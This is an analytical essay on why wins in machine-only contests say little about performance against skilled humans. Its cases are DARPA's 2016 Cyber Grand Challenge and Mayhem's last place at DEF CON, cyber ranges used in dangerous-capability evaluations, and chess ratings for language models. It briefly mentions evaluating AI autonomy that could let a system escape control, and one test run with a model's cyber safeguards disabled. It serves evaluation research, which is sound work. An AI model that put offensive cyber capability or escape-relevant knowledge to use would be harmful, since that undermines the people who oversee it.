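# Why contests between machines mislead about performance against skilled humans

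## Machine-only contests, mixed contests and the inference between them

In August 2016, a program called Mayhem won a machine-only hacking tournament in Las Vegas. Within days, it competed against fourteen human teams in another tournament there and finished last.

DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, ran the event that Mayhem won and described it as the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. LegitBS (2016), the group that organised the human event, published the table with Mayhem at the bottom. Programmers have also pitted programs against each other at poker, chess, StarCraft and Go, and onlookers often assume the winner is near or above expert human level. They are sometimes right, and knowing what a win in each kind of contest measures helps to tell when.

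### Contests, ranges and evaluations

A machine-only contest is a competition in which every entrant is an autonomous system and no human may help during play. People write the software beforehand, often over years. Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that an air gap (no network connection) cut the competing computers off from outside help in 2016. Schneier, in *Robot Hacking Games*, counts at least seven Chinese competitions of that name from 2017 on and mentions that teams combining people and AI sometimes take part, which means the editions that admit such teams are not machine-only.

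In a mixed contest, AI systems and human teams face the same tasks or each other, and appear on one scoreboard. The human tournament of 2016, the Capture the Flag event at the DEF CON hacker conference, became a mixed contest when its organisers invited Mayhem. A later example is the AI vs Human CTF Challenge of March 2025 on the training platform Hack The Box. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, entered Claude there in a field of 161 teams, eight of them AI. (The field of a contest is simply the set of its entrants. Every rank is a rank within some field.)

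Mixed contests are easy to confuse with mixed teams. Xi, Shao and colleagues run a hacking competition built around language models, and in *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) they sort entries by autonomy. In some entries a person steers the model throughout, in some an agent works alone, and some combine the two. They point out that the final answers alone are not enough to tell whether the model or the person steering it deserves the credit. A scoreboard that lists an "AI team" therefore can't support a claim about machines unless it also records who did what.

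Both 2016 tournaments were capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), in which teams score by recovering secret strings ("flags") from deliberately vulnerable systems. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes two main formats.

The Jeopardy format is more common and consists of separate puzzles that do not change or counter the player's moves. One example is a remote server running a program with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into memory outside its allotted space. The player sends such an input, the program crashes, and the crash prints the flag. No team can disturb another team's copy of the puzzle, but a team's score can still depend on the other teams because many organisers set a puzzle's final value by how many teams solved it.

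In the attack-defence format, each team runs services that it must keep working and repair while attacking the other teams. Organisers typically award points at regular intervals, such as every minute, and withhold them from a team that has protected a service by switching it off. The machine-only tournament of 2016 followed this pattern, with entrants searching unfamiliar programs for flaws, patching their own copies and attacking their rivals' copies in repeated rounds. A team's score in this format depends heavily on its opponents. Janse van Rensburg and Baker warn that when skill is uneven, a strong team can seize the servers early and make them almost impenetrable, so that some teams never land a successful attack. A lopsided win may therefore reflect the losers' weakness as much as the winner's skill.

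A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones because even expert-level CTF tasks test particular skills in isolation, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The range has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, AISI estimates that humans would need about 20 hours to complete them.

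AISI uses ranges for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as attacking a network unaided. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running such tests, treats them as separate from measuring general safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists their subjects: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research itself, and the autonomy that could let a system escape control. It also distinguishes capability from propensity, which is how inclined a system is to use its capabilities. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent dangerous-capability test in which OpenAI models worked on a simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled and without human help.

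An evaluation of this sort has only one entrant, so it is not a contest, but it poses the same problem of interpretation. Readers want to know how the entrant would do against a person, and no person took part. The usual approach is to compare the result with a human baseline, which is a measured or estimated human result on the same task. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimated baseline.

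### The inference and its four premises

*Wired* drew the inference almost at once after the 2016 machine tournament, running Cade Metz's article about it under the headline "Hackers Don't Have to Be Human Anymore. This Bot Battle Proves It". Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today’s cybersecurity risks* quoted the headline, then questioned how much the event had to do with real networks. But DARPA's own programme manager, Mike Walker, expected Mayhem to come last against people.

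The general inference is that a system that won a contest among machines is therefore near or above the level of skilled humans. Call the winner W, the other machines M and the skilled humans H. The win establishes that W outscored M under the conditions of that contest, but the conclusion compares W with H under the conditions in which people compete. Reaching that conclusion from the win requires four premises.

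1. The field was strong by human standards.
2. A record against these entrants predicts a record against different ones.
3. The rules, tasks and interface match those that humans compete under.
4. The targets or opponents respond as humans would.

A machine-only scoreboard ranks the entrants but doesn't show how strong the field is. If every entrant became much worse by a similar amount, the order of finish could stay exactly the same. Relating the results to human performance requires an anchor from outside the contest, meaning an opponent or task of known human difficulty. The seven finalists in 2016 had no such result from the DEF CON contest, because no machine had ever played in it. Without an anchor, readers can overrate the winner of a weak field. They can also underrate the last-placed system in a field far above human level, even though that system may beat every person alive.

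Even if the field is strong, so that M and H are about level, W beating M does not guarantee that W would beat H. The inference works if skill is a single quantity, like height, but fails if results depend on who meets whom, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every option beats one rival and loses to another. Programs in a field may share a weakness, for instance because their builders used the same techniques, and then it puts none of them at a disadvantage against the others. Brumley gives a plausible candidate from hacking: the machine looks only for the kinds of flaw that people have programmed it to look for, while human attackers invent new kinds. A program may also do much better against people than its record suggests, if it regularly lost to rivals that exploit some weakness faster than any person could.

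A contest result depends on the rules, tasks and interface as well as on the system. Organisers of a machine-only event can feed entrants clean, structured data, choose problems that suit automatic scoring, and run rounds too fast for a person to follow. A win there may depend heavily on conditions that no human competition offers. When the same system enters a human event, it may struggle because it connects poorly to the new game, even though its skill is unchanged. A member of Mayhem's team, on ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, called the match against people "not an entirely fair comparison due to technical issues". The speaker has a stake in the matter, but Mayhem's last-place finish may have understated the program's ability.

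Tests also differ in how the opponent responds. A puzzle does not react and a rival program reacts in the ways its builders provided for, but a human defender may notice something odd in a log, grow suspicious and change the plan altogether. AISI acknowledges that its April ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so it cannot say for sure whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Such a test will often overstate the attacker's ability. It may also understate it, because people reuse passwords, open attachments they should not and ignore alarms, and a simulated network without people may offer an attacker none of these openings.

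The premises can fail separately, and changing the contest may fix some without fixing others. If human teams and an AI entrant share a Jeopardy scoreboard, nobody has to guess how strong the field is by human standards. Differences in tools and interface shrink if everyone works on the same files. But how the AI would fare against an opponent who fights back is still unknown, because nobody in a Jeopardy contest does.

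### Better than whom

"Near or above skilled humans" is a loose phrase, and much of the disagreement about such results comes from hearing different things in it. Three claims need separating:

- The system is better than the other machines.
- The system is better than a typical human entrant.
- The system is better than the best humans.

A win in a machine-only contest directly supports the claim about other machines, at least for that day and those rules. Luck can decide a single event, as it can in contests between people. The win supports the two claims about humans only if the four premises also hold.

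The modest-sounding claim about a typical human entrant is the hardest to pin down, because its meaning depends on the contest. PicoCTF is aimed at high-school pupils, while DARPA described the DEF CON final as a game for the world's best vulnerability researchers. A system could be far better than the typical PicoCTF entrant and far worse than the typical DEF CON finalist. Percentages such as "top quarter of competitors" have the same weakness, because they depend on who took part and can change even when the system does not.

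The claim about the best humans is clearer, since one team of people doing better under fair conditions would disprove it. It also requires the most evidence, because the best people have to take part, try hard, and have time to understand their opponent.

Mayhem was the best of seven machines, but it finished below all fourteen human teams in the DEF CON final, so that weekend it was not better than the best human teams or even the typical team there. The result doesn't show whether Mayhem was better than the typical professional who looks for software flaws, because people of ordinary skill do not reach that final. It was wrong to take the machine tournament as proof of superhuman hacking, but Mayhem's last place is not enough evidence to call it weak by human standards.

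Before the event, Walker told MIT Technology Review's *DARPA Hopes Automation Can Create the Perfect Hacker* that such software could be valuable without matching elite hackers, because anything that finds flaws faster helps. Even a program that did beat them would face obstacles that no CTF includes. The Brookings commentary notes that a program that finds a flaw in a vendor's product usually cannot fix it until the vendor issues a patch, and that security staff often have to wait for a weekly or monthly slot to make changes.

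### What a false premise does to the conclusion

Each premise can fail in a way that makes the system look better or worse than it is, so a critic who finds a flaw in a contest must still argue for the direction of the error. Flaws may also partly cancel. A program might face weak opponents, which would inflate its result, and have clumsy tools, which would lower it, and nobody has measured either effect.

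A false premise removes a reason to believe the conclusion but gives no reason to believe the opposite. Mayhem's win on 4 August 2016 was poor evidence that it could beat the DEF CON teams, and it would have been equally poor evidence if Mayhem had gone on to beat them. Only the second contest, in which Mayhem played those teams, could settle the question.

This point of logic matters in practice for dangerous-capability evaluations, because there is often no second contest, and nobody wants the real event to serve as one. A critic may show that a cyber range lacked defenders, that its tasks were artificial or that its human baseline was a guess. Any of these would mean that success on the range does not prove the model could do the same to a defended network, but none would show that it could not. The *Singapore Consensus* holds that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule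 out a given harmful capability, and discrediting a test that a model has passed does not rule one out either.

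## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and the human final that followed

Mayhem won the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a three-year programme to build computers that find and repair software flaws without human help. Davidson (2017), in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, counts 104 teams at the start, 28 in a qualifying round in 2015 and seven in the final. The programme's rules, quoted in *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), called for the speed of automation together with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human experts". DARPA released the score files afterwards, so outsiders could assess how good the winning score was.

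### How the machine final worked

Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, lists 96 rounds in a little over nine hours on 4 August 2016. DARPA supplied each team with 64 servers, which nobody could touch once play began.

The programs in the contest ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA wrote for the purpose. DECREE has only seven system calls, which are the requests a program can make to the operating system, compared with more than 300 in Linux. The seven calls end the program, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory and fetch random numbers. Having so few helped because many analysis tools simulate a program's behaviour, and their builders have to model every call the program might make (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018, *Mechanical Phish*). These researchers belonged to Shellphish, the team whose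 system, also called Mechanical Phish, came third. In *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), Team Shellphish reported that many members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

DARPA released 82 small network services over the day, each with at least one planted flaw, and usually kept 15 in play at a time. A machine could submit a repaired version of a service, a filter for its network traffic, or an attack on a particular rival's copy. An attack had to take control of what the program did next or leak four bytes of secret data, so crashing the service was not enough. All the other machines could see each repaired version and could search it for remaining flaws or copy it.

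For each service in each round, a machine scored

100 × availability × security × evaluation.

- Availability runs from 0 to 1. It falls if a repaired service loses functions, slows down or takes up much more memory.
- Security is 2 if no rival attacked the service successfully in that round, and 1 if any rival did.
- Evaluation is 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine itself attacked successfully on that service.

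A machine earned the maximum of 400 points for a service if the service ran perfectly, no rival broke into it, and the machine broke into the same service on all six rivals. A machine that did nothing still earned 200 points for a service if no rival broke into it, and 100 if any did.

When a machine repaired a service, the service went offline for a round and scored nothing. A machine that was not attacking anyone immediately lost 200 points if it repaired a service that nobody was attacking. It gained 100 points for each later round in which the repair stopped an attack that would have succeeded, so the repair raised the machine's score overall only if it stopped attacks in more than two rounds. Price and colleagues report that the machines proved a flaw in only 20 of the 82 services, so most repairs had no attack to stop.

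### How Mayhem found and repaired flaws

Mayhem searched for flaws in two ways at once. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs and watching for a crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and, at each point where the program could branch, calculates what input would send it each way. Brumley, quoted in Defense One (2016), said the fuzzer found shallow flaws quickly but got stuck on complicated conditions, while the symbolic executor got deep into a program but was sometimes too slow to explore it. The two shared a database of inputs that had reached new parts of the code, so each could build on what the other found. Brumley put the final tally at 67% of flaws for fuzzing and 33% for symbolic execution, though the fuzzer often succeeded only because the symbolic executor had already brought it to a promising spot.

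To defend a program, Mayhem could add general protections, whether or not it had found a flaw, and specific safety checks where a crash occurred. It generated tests from the original program and replayed them on the repaired one to see whether anything had broken or slowed down. Then it had to decide whether to use the repair. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast, team captain Alex Rebert says that Mayhem repaired programs selectively. If it found a flaw within seconds, for example, other machines would probably find it too, and a repair was worth the lost round. The team also had Mayhem bluff. When it could crash a service but not exploit it, it sent the crash to its rivals, because a rival might take its own service offline for a needless repair.

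### What each system gained over doing nothing

Mayhem won with 270,042 points, 8,006 more than the runner-up, Xandra, despite breaking down partway through. Its builders saw from the traffic records that it had stopped sending anything, but because of the air gap they could do little except check that the machine was still drawing power. Nighswander (2017), a member of Mayhem's team, dates the start of the trouble to about round 30 in a mailing-list post, *CGC Wrapup Video*. Team Shellphish found that Mayhem's last successful attack was in round 49.

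In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) went through the raw data for all 96 rounds and concluded that Mayhem did nothing for the last 30 or so because it was taking too long to receive data. fuzyll then calculated that a machine that left every service alone and attacked nobody would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and a $750,000 prize. Mayhem's score matched this idle machine's exactly from round 71 to round 94. In the final round it was 100 points lower, probably because Mayhem replaced one program, a change recorded in Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round*. It is therefore more accurate to say that Mayhem did almost nothing during those last rounds.

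Adding up fuzyll's round-by-round figures puts Mayhem 11,701 points ahead of the idle machine at the end of round 29 and 11,542 ahead at the end of the game. It gained its whole margin in the first 30 rounds and lost 159 points of it in the other 66. Mayhem therefore won by playing well early, not by sitting idle, and its rivals were unable to hurt its score much after it broke down. From round 71 to round 94, the inert Mayhem outscored five of the six machines that were still running, all except Xandra.

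Team Shellphish separately estimated the do-nothing score at 255,678. They counted a service as exploited in every round after the first successful attack on any team, whereas fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack succeeded. The table compares each system with both estimates. Its last two columns come from Davidson, who calculated the points each system gained or lost through defence, separately for services that nobody exploited and services that somebody did.

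| System | Final score | Compared with doing nothing (fuzyll) | Compared with doing nothing (Team Shellphish) | Defence of services nobody exploited (Davidson) | Defence of services somebody exploited (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | +11,542 | +14,364 | −477 | +8,849 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | +3,536 | +6,358 | −13,441 | +15,071 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | −4,048 | −1,226 | −25,308 | +13,162 |
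| Rubeus | 251,759 | −6,741 | −3,919 | −10,901 | +473 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | −10,966 | −8,144 | −25,385 | +8,188 |
| Jima | 246,437 | −12,063 | −9,241 | −10,903 | +244 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | −22,252 | −19,430 | −27,971 | +3,280 |

On either estimate, five of the seven finalists would have scored more by doing nothing. fuzyll warns that the do-nothing score may be too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired services might have worked against a machine that repaired none. Team Shellphish doubts there were many such attacks, since Mayhem repaired only ten services.

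Davidson's figures show that every system gained points by defending services that somebody exploited, so the repairs were often good. Every system also lost points on services that were never in danger, and for most of them this loss was larger than the gain. Mayhem lost almost nothing that way. Davidson ranks it sixth of seven for attack, sixth for defence and first for availability over the whole game, although the long breakdown lowered its attack and defence rankings.

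### How strong was the field?

The field's strength by human standards looks doubtful. Counting each service in each round separately, the machines had 1,422 chances to attack. fuzyll's totals imply that at least one machine successfully attacked a rival in 259 of them, or 18%. The idle machine scored so well because no machine had a working attack in the other 82%, despite the planted flaws. A stronger field would have lowered its score towards half of what an idle machine earns when no attack on it succeeds.

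The flaws that the machines did exploit were mostly simple. Chris Eagle, one of the designers of the scoring, wrote in a message reproduced in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) that most were stack overflows, a kind of buffer overflow. Eagle considered only one attack on the heap, the memory that a program claims as it runs, a legitimate success.

But a system could hack well and still score poorly in this game. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 services, more than any other system, and still finished below the idle machine. A few hours before the start, its builders decided to have it repair everything it could, because they assumed that rivals would exploit about 70% of services. It lost about 17,000 points in the rounds when services were offline. Team Shellphish calculate that it would have come first instead of third, with 271,506 points, if it had repaired each service only after launching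 its own attack on that service.

The machines were also better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In the qualifying round, entrants had 24 hours and only needed to crash a program. Together they found flaws in at least 99 of 131 programs. In the final, Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 services but turned only 15 into attacks, partly because a stray line of code had disabled its attacks on any service made of several programs. The machines were also very quick at some tasks. Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reports that six of the seven repaired a copy of Heartbleed, a notorious real-world flaw from 2014, within minutes. A post in Dailydave's *DARPA CGC Recap* (2017) describes one machine attacking and another blocking the attack in less time than very good people, at least when using unfamiliar tools, would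 need to get the attack working.

The next morning, Dave Aitel gave a sceptical reading of the results on the security mailing list Dailydave (2016). He wrote that the scores were very close, so the teams had basically the same strategy and technology, and that there were no breakthroughs. Only two systems had solved some of the intermediate problems, and Aitel suspected that these techniques were near their limit.

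The argument from close scores is weak. The idle machine would have scored 96% of Mayhem's total with no technology, so the formula was bound to produce close scores. Better support for Aitel's conclusion comes from Team Shellphish's remark that all seven systems used the same open-source fuzzer, AFL, and so may have shared its blind spots.

None of these figures compares the machines with people. The closest comparison comes from a Mayhem developer who also captained one of the world's best human teams, and who thought the problems ranged from easy to "maybe slightly hard". The machines were probably weak by the standards of such players, but it is unclear whether they were weak by those of ordinary security staff.

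### Mayhem among fourteen human teams

The DEF CON contest began the day after the machine final and ran for about 48 hours. Its organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate, had planned for a machine entrant since 2015. They explain in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) that they had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge format for everyone. All the programs ran on DECREE. Teams could no longer log in to the servers that ran their services or launch attacks themselves. They uploaded repairs and attacks to a scoring system that used the same interface as DARPA's.

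Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, won with 113,555 points in the final table from Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016). Mayhem came fifteenth with 72,047, which was 63% of the winner's total and 1,321 points, or 1.8%, below the fourteenth team's 73,368. The organisers said Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game. According to Brumley, it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

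Scores in the middle of the table were close. Only 8,812 points separated Mayhem from seventh place, while PPP beat the second-placed team by 14,664. Mayhem's score was close to those of many of the world's best teams but far below PPP's.

Even so, Mayhem's 63% of the points is not a direct measure of its relative skill. If the DEF CON scoring rewarded idle but working services as DARPA's did, every team earned some of its points just by keeping its services running. In the machine final, a system that did nothing would have scored 96% as much as the winner. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent score for the DEF CON game, so it is impossible to tell how many of Mayhem's 72,047 points came from hacking.

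### Why Mayhem came last

The simplest explanation is that Mayhem reasoned less well than the people did. The human contest used about a dozen very hard programs, while the machine final had used 82 easier ones. This removed much of Mayhem's advantage, which was speed across many targets. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, another episode of Vamosi's podcast, a developer called Ned, who worked on Mayhem and played for PPP, says Mayhem was designed to find inputs that crash a program. Turning a crash into a working attack, he says, often means combining it with other techniques or a second flaw, and a person has to have taught the machine how.

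Mayhem did, however, produce one well-attested exploit. PPP's players, including the well-known hacker George Hotz, had found a flaw that let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but they were struggling to exploit it. Mayhem then used the same flaw against them. Its attack made the program restore the wrong variables from memory and exploited the resulting confusion in several stages. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's repairs. PPP's members trusted these more than a human team's, which might have contained a hidden back door. Mayhem's reasoning was clearly uneven, but on some problems it was better than the winners'.

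Mayhem's builders attribute its result mainly to technical faults. DARPA had kept its scoring software secret for fear of leaks, so the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version of the interface and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The records of network traffic, which teams study to learn what a program does and to copy rivals' attacks, had sender and receiver swapped. People noticed the error at once and corrected for it, but Mayhem could not interpret the data until Rebert spent a night of the contest fixing the problem. Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

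The fault certainly hurt Mayhem, but it also partly reflects ability, because the human teams had the same faulty records and coped. It should be excluded from a comparison of skill at finding flaws alone, but included in a comparison of how well each side plays an unfamiliar game. Rebert's repair, on the other hand, helped Mayhem. The organisers had relaxed the rules to let people work on its side, so Mayhem reached its score of 72,047 with some human help.

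The fault could easily explain Mayhem's last place, since less than 2% more points would have lifted it to fourteenth. Matching tenth place would have taken 8% more points, and matching PPP 58% more. The builders have published no estimate of the points they lost, but a fault that kept Mayhem from "a few more" crashes is unlikely to explain the whole gap to PPP.

At least two of the human teams also had machines, so the event was not simply human against machine. Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, ran Mechanical Phish alongside its people. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that the system started its own search from records of how the players had interacted with a program, which let it reach parts of the program it would not have reached alone. Mechanical Phish produced more than half of the vulnerabilities that the combined team found. PPP had a small fuzzing system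 of its own.

It is hard to say how much this help mattered. Shellphish finished tenth, 5,997 points ahead of Mayhem, which had beaten Mechanical Phish in the machine final. That fits the idea that people and a machine together do better than a machine alone, but Shellphish was a strong team before it had a machine, and a mixed team's score does not show how much each contributed. PPP had another advantage, because several of its members had helped to build Mayhem and had worked with DARPA's format for two years. They therefore knew both the game and this opponent unusually well.

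The format favoured Mayhem because the organisers replaced their usual variety of systems with DECREE, the only environment it could handle. Mayhem could hardly have played in a normal DEF CON final. The human teams had some warning, since DECREE programs had appeared in the 2015 and 2016 qualifying rounds, and they could practise on a simulator, but they still had to learn a new operating system and build tools for it. However, the choice of a few very hard programs and the longer playing time favoured people. The size of these opposing biases cannot be measured from the scores.

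### How far one weekend's result can go

The people involved drew different conclusions from these results. Walker, the programme manager, said in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that the machine final had given clear proof of principle, and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight, which also did not go very far. Brumley called Mayhem competitive with the human teams. Davidson, whose machine had come second to Mayhem, listed among the programme's shortcomings that the systems were "easily beaten by human teams". To fuzyll, the do-nothing score showed that the machines were still far from taking anyone's job.

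Walker's claim is the easiest to support, because a single success is enough for a proof of principle. Seven machines found, exploited and repaired flaws in unfamiliar programs for nine hours with no human help. Mayhem's zero-byte exploit shows that a machine could, at least once, beat elite players to a difficult attack. Neither result shows how often a machine would beat them.

Brumley and Davidson are describing the same table of scores. "Easily beaten" is a fair description of the result against PPP, but too strong for the team that finished 1.8% ahead. A gap that small might not hold if the contest were repeated. In the machine final, Team Shellphish found that scores for identical, untouched services differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between teams, enough to have changed the order of several places below the winner. The DEF CON organisers ran different software, so their margin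 of error may have been smaller or larger, but they too had to correct the scores after the event because of a mistake in how they re-ran attacks.

The 2016 results show that Mayhem, as it was that weekend, was not close to the best human team, and none of the known faults is likely to account for its deficit of 41,508 points. It is unknown whether Mayhem was really worse than the teams just above it. Finding out would have required more contests, with a working interface and, for comparison, the score a team would get by doing nothing, but Mayhem's builders never got them. DARPA held no second Cyber Grand Challenge. Carney explains in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that entrants in that later contest worked on well-known open-source projects instead.

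## Winning a field and the level of the field

Mayhem could be compared with people because a human tournament began the next day. Most winners of machine-only contests never meet a human opponent, so anyone who calls them expert has to assume that the field was strong by human standards. Chess is a good case for examining that assumption because people and programs both have ratings that look alike.

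### What a rating difference predicts

Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91.

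Predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. Adding the same constant c to everyone's rating changes no predictions, because (R_B + c) − (R_A + c) = R_B − R_A. Games within a group therefore cannot show whether everyone's rating is too high or too low by the same amount. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, gives the example of a part of the world where everyone's rating is 200 points too low. The ratings there work well as long as nobody plays outsiders.

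In a contest among machines, the organisers can set the zero point of the rating scale anywhere. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a chess league for language models in which they set the rating of the lowest-rated model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came top with 1325, which means only that it was rated 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2. A person rated 1325 is a modest club player, but the match between the numbers is a coincidence. Comparing Gemini with people requires an anchor from outside the league.

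### The Kaggle exhibition of August 2025

Game Arena, which belongs to Google's data-science platform Kaggle, opened with a three-day chess knockout among eight general-purpose language models. The organisers did not present it as expert play, and Google acknowledged in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that specialised engines such as Stockfish would certainly beat every model.

The models received the position as text and had no tools. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0, as Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*. OpenAI's o3 won its semi-final 4–0 and then beat xAI's Grok 4 by the same score in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

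Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, commented on the final and put o3 at around 1200 and Grok 4 at around 800, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. The organisers estimated higher human-equivalent ratings, which Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives as 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

If no game is drawn, the chance of a 4–0 sweep is the expected score per game raised to the fourth power. The table gives this chance for both sets of estimates, for the later Game Arena league and for two imaginary grandmasters.

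| Ratings from | o3 or stronger player | Grok 4 or weaker player | Gap | Expected score | Chance of 4–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen | 1200 | 800 | 400 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Organisers' human-equivalent estimates | 1686 | 1395 | 291 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Game Arena league (lowest model at 0) | 1009 | 773 | 236 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Two imaginary grandmasters | 2800 | 2509 | 291 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

A sweep would not be surprising in any row. Real grandmasters would sweep less often because they draw many games. If they drew a quarter of their games, the stronger player would win about 72% of all games and still sweep the match about 26% of the time.

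Four games are weak evidence even about the gap between the two players. If o3 and Grok 4 had been exactly equal and never drew, o3 would still have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning 4–0. The league is much better evidence, since each pair of models played 40 games. But more games only measure the gap more precisely, and don't determine the constant that would put the models' ratings on a human scale.

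The moves are better evidence of the level of play. The grandmaster Luke McShane analysed a game from the final for The Spectator. On move 12, o3 gave away its queen. Four moves later, Grok 4 took a pawn with its own queen and lost the queen to a knight that attacked it and the king at once. McShane (2025), in *LLM chess*, called the general quality of play woeful, though much better than a couple of years earlier. Carlsen, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*, compared Grok to a club player who has learnt opening theory and knows nothing else.

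Grandmasters who judge a player by its moves also anchor the result to human skill, because they have seen the mistakes people make at each level. Testers use a similar anchor for cyber ranges when they rely on estimates of how long an expert would take. Judging by moves is imprecise, and Carlsen's rating of o3 differed from the organisers' by 486 points.

That disagreement makes a large difference to how strong the players in the later league look. Adding 191 points to every rating in the league puts o3 at Carlsen's figure of 1200 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1516. Adding 677 puts o3 at the organisers' figure of 1686 and Gemini at 2002. Gemini would be an ordinary club player in the first case and a strong one in the second, but the predicted results within the league are the same in both.

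### How the organisers reached a human rating

According to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Game Arena's organisers relate its ratings to an outside scale by matching the models against Stockfish at several reduced skill levels. They then look up the ratings of those levels on CCRL, a long-running rating list for chess engines. They presumably obtained the August 2025 estimates in the same way. They warn that the method is less reliable for models outside the range of the Stockfish levels.

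None of these games involves a person. Engines play each other to produce the CCRL list, so the "human" rating of o3 came from comparing one machine-only scale with another. The link between Stockfish's levels and CCRL is also approximate. Joost VandeVondele, who added Stockfish's target-rating setting, tied it to a single engine rated about 2000 on CCRL. In a note reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), VandeVondele called the anchoring "a bit weak" and said the aim was mostly internal consistency. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the developers later recalibrated the setting, but still against CCRL.

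The lowest rating the setting allows is 1320. The organisers' figure of 1395 for Grok 4 is just above that, and both of Carlsen's figures are below it. A player whose true rating was 800 would score about one point in 21 games against a 1320 opponent. The player would probably lose every game of a short match, and the result would look much the same if their true rating were 600 or 400.

Other experiments have shown the same floor effect. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) describes 20-game tests against Stockfish at 1320, in which models chose from a list of candidate moves. Five models typically ended in positions about as hopeless as those of a player choosing at random. The models may well differ in strength, but this opponent was too strong to show it. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) compares two sets of ratings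 for chess engines written by AI agents, one from games among the engines and one from games against outside anchors. The two sets agreed closely for the 12 engines within the anchors' range (a correlation of 0.94). Below about 1500, games against the anchors could not separate the engines.

A contest can also include an anchor as an entrant. *ChessArena* (2025) describes another competition in which language models earn ratings by playing each other. According to Wizwand's *SOTA Chess benchmarks and papers with code*, which collects published results, the highest rating on ChessArena's leaderboard is 2220 and belongs to Maia-1100, a neural network trained to make the moves that amateurs would make. On Lichess, a site where people play each other online, Maia-1100 is rated about 1628 for slow games. Every language model on the leaderboard was therefore weaker than a network that imitates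 amateurs, though a reader who saw only the 2220 rating might take the leader for a player of master strength.

### Engine ratings against human ratings

Chess engines have had ratings for decades, but their builders still disagree about how those ratings relate to human ones. One reason is that strong players seldom play engines in serious games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) calls rated games against people the gold standard for measuring a chess program, but also describes them as slow, expensive and open to bias, since the people who accept a challenge from an unknown bot may be unusual. In *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a discussion between JJJ and Laskos, JJJ proposed that a player rated about 2800 should play a top engine, with every draw counting as a human win. JJJ expected that even ten games would be hard to arrange.

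Ten games would not settle much anyway. If Carlsen's rating is 2850, the formula predicts that he would score about one point in 76 games against an engine with a true human-scale rating of 3600, and one in 134 against an engine at 3700. Telling these two engines apart would take thousands of games against the best player in the world. An engine's rating in this region therefore comes from beating other engines, which got their ratings by beating still others, and human results enter only much lower on the scale. Every step depends on the formula holding and on a rating point meaning the same thing throughout the scale.

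Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has also developed engines, compared the CCRL rating list with a rival list, CEGT, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* The lists roughly agreed on engines near 3500, but for engines at the level of strong amateurs, between 2100 and 2400, CCRL's ratings were about 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributed the gap to the different statistical programs behind the lists and suspected that the truth lay in between, which would mean that CCRL rates these engines too highly.

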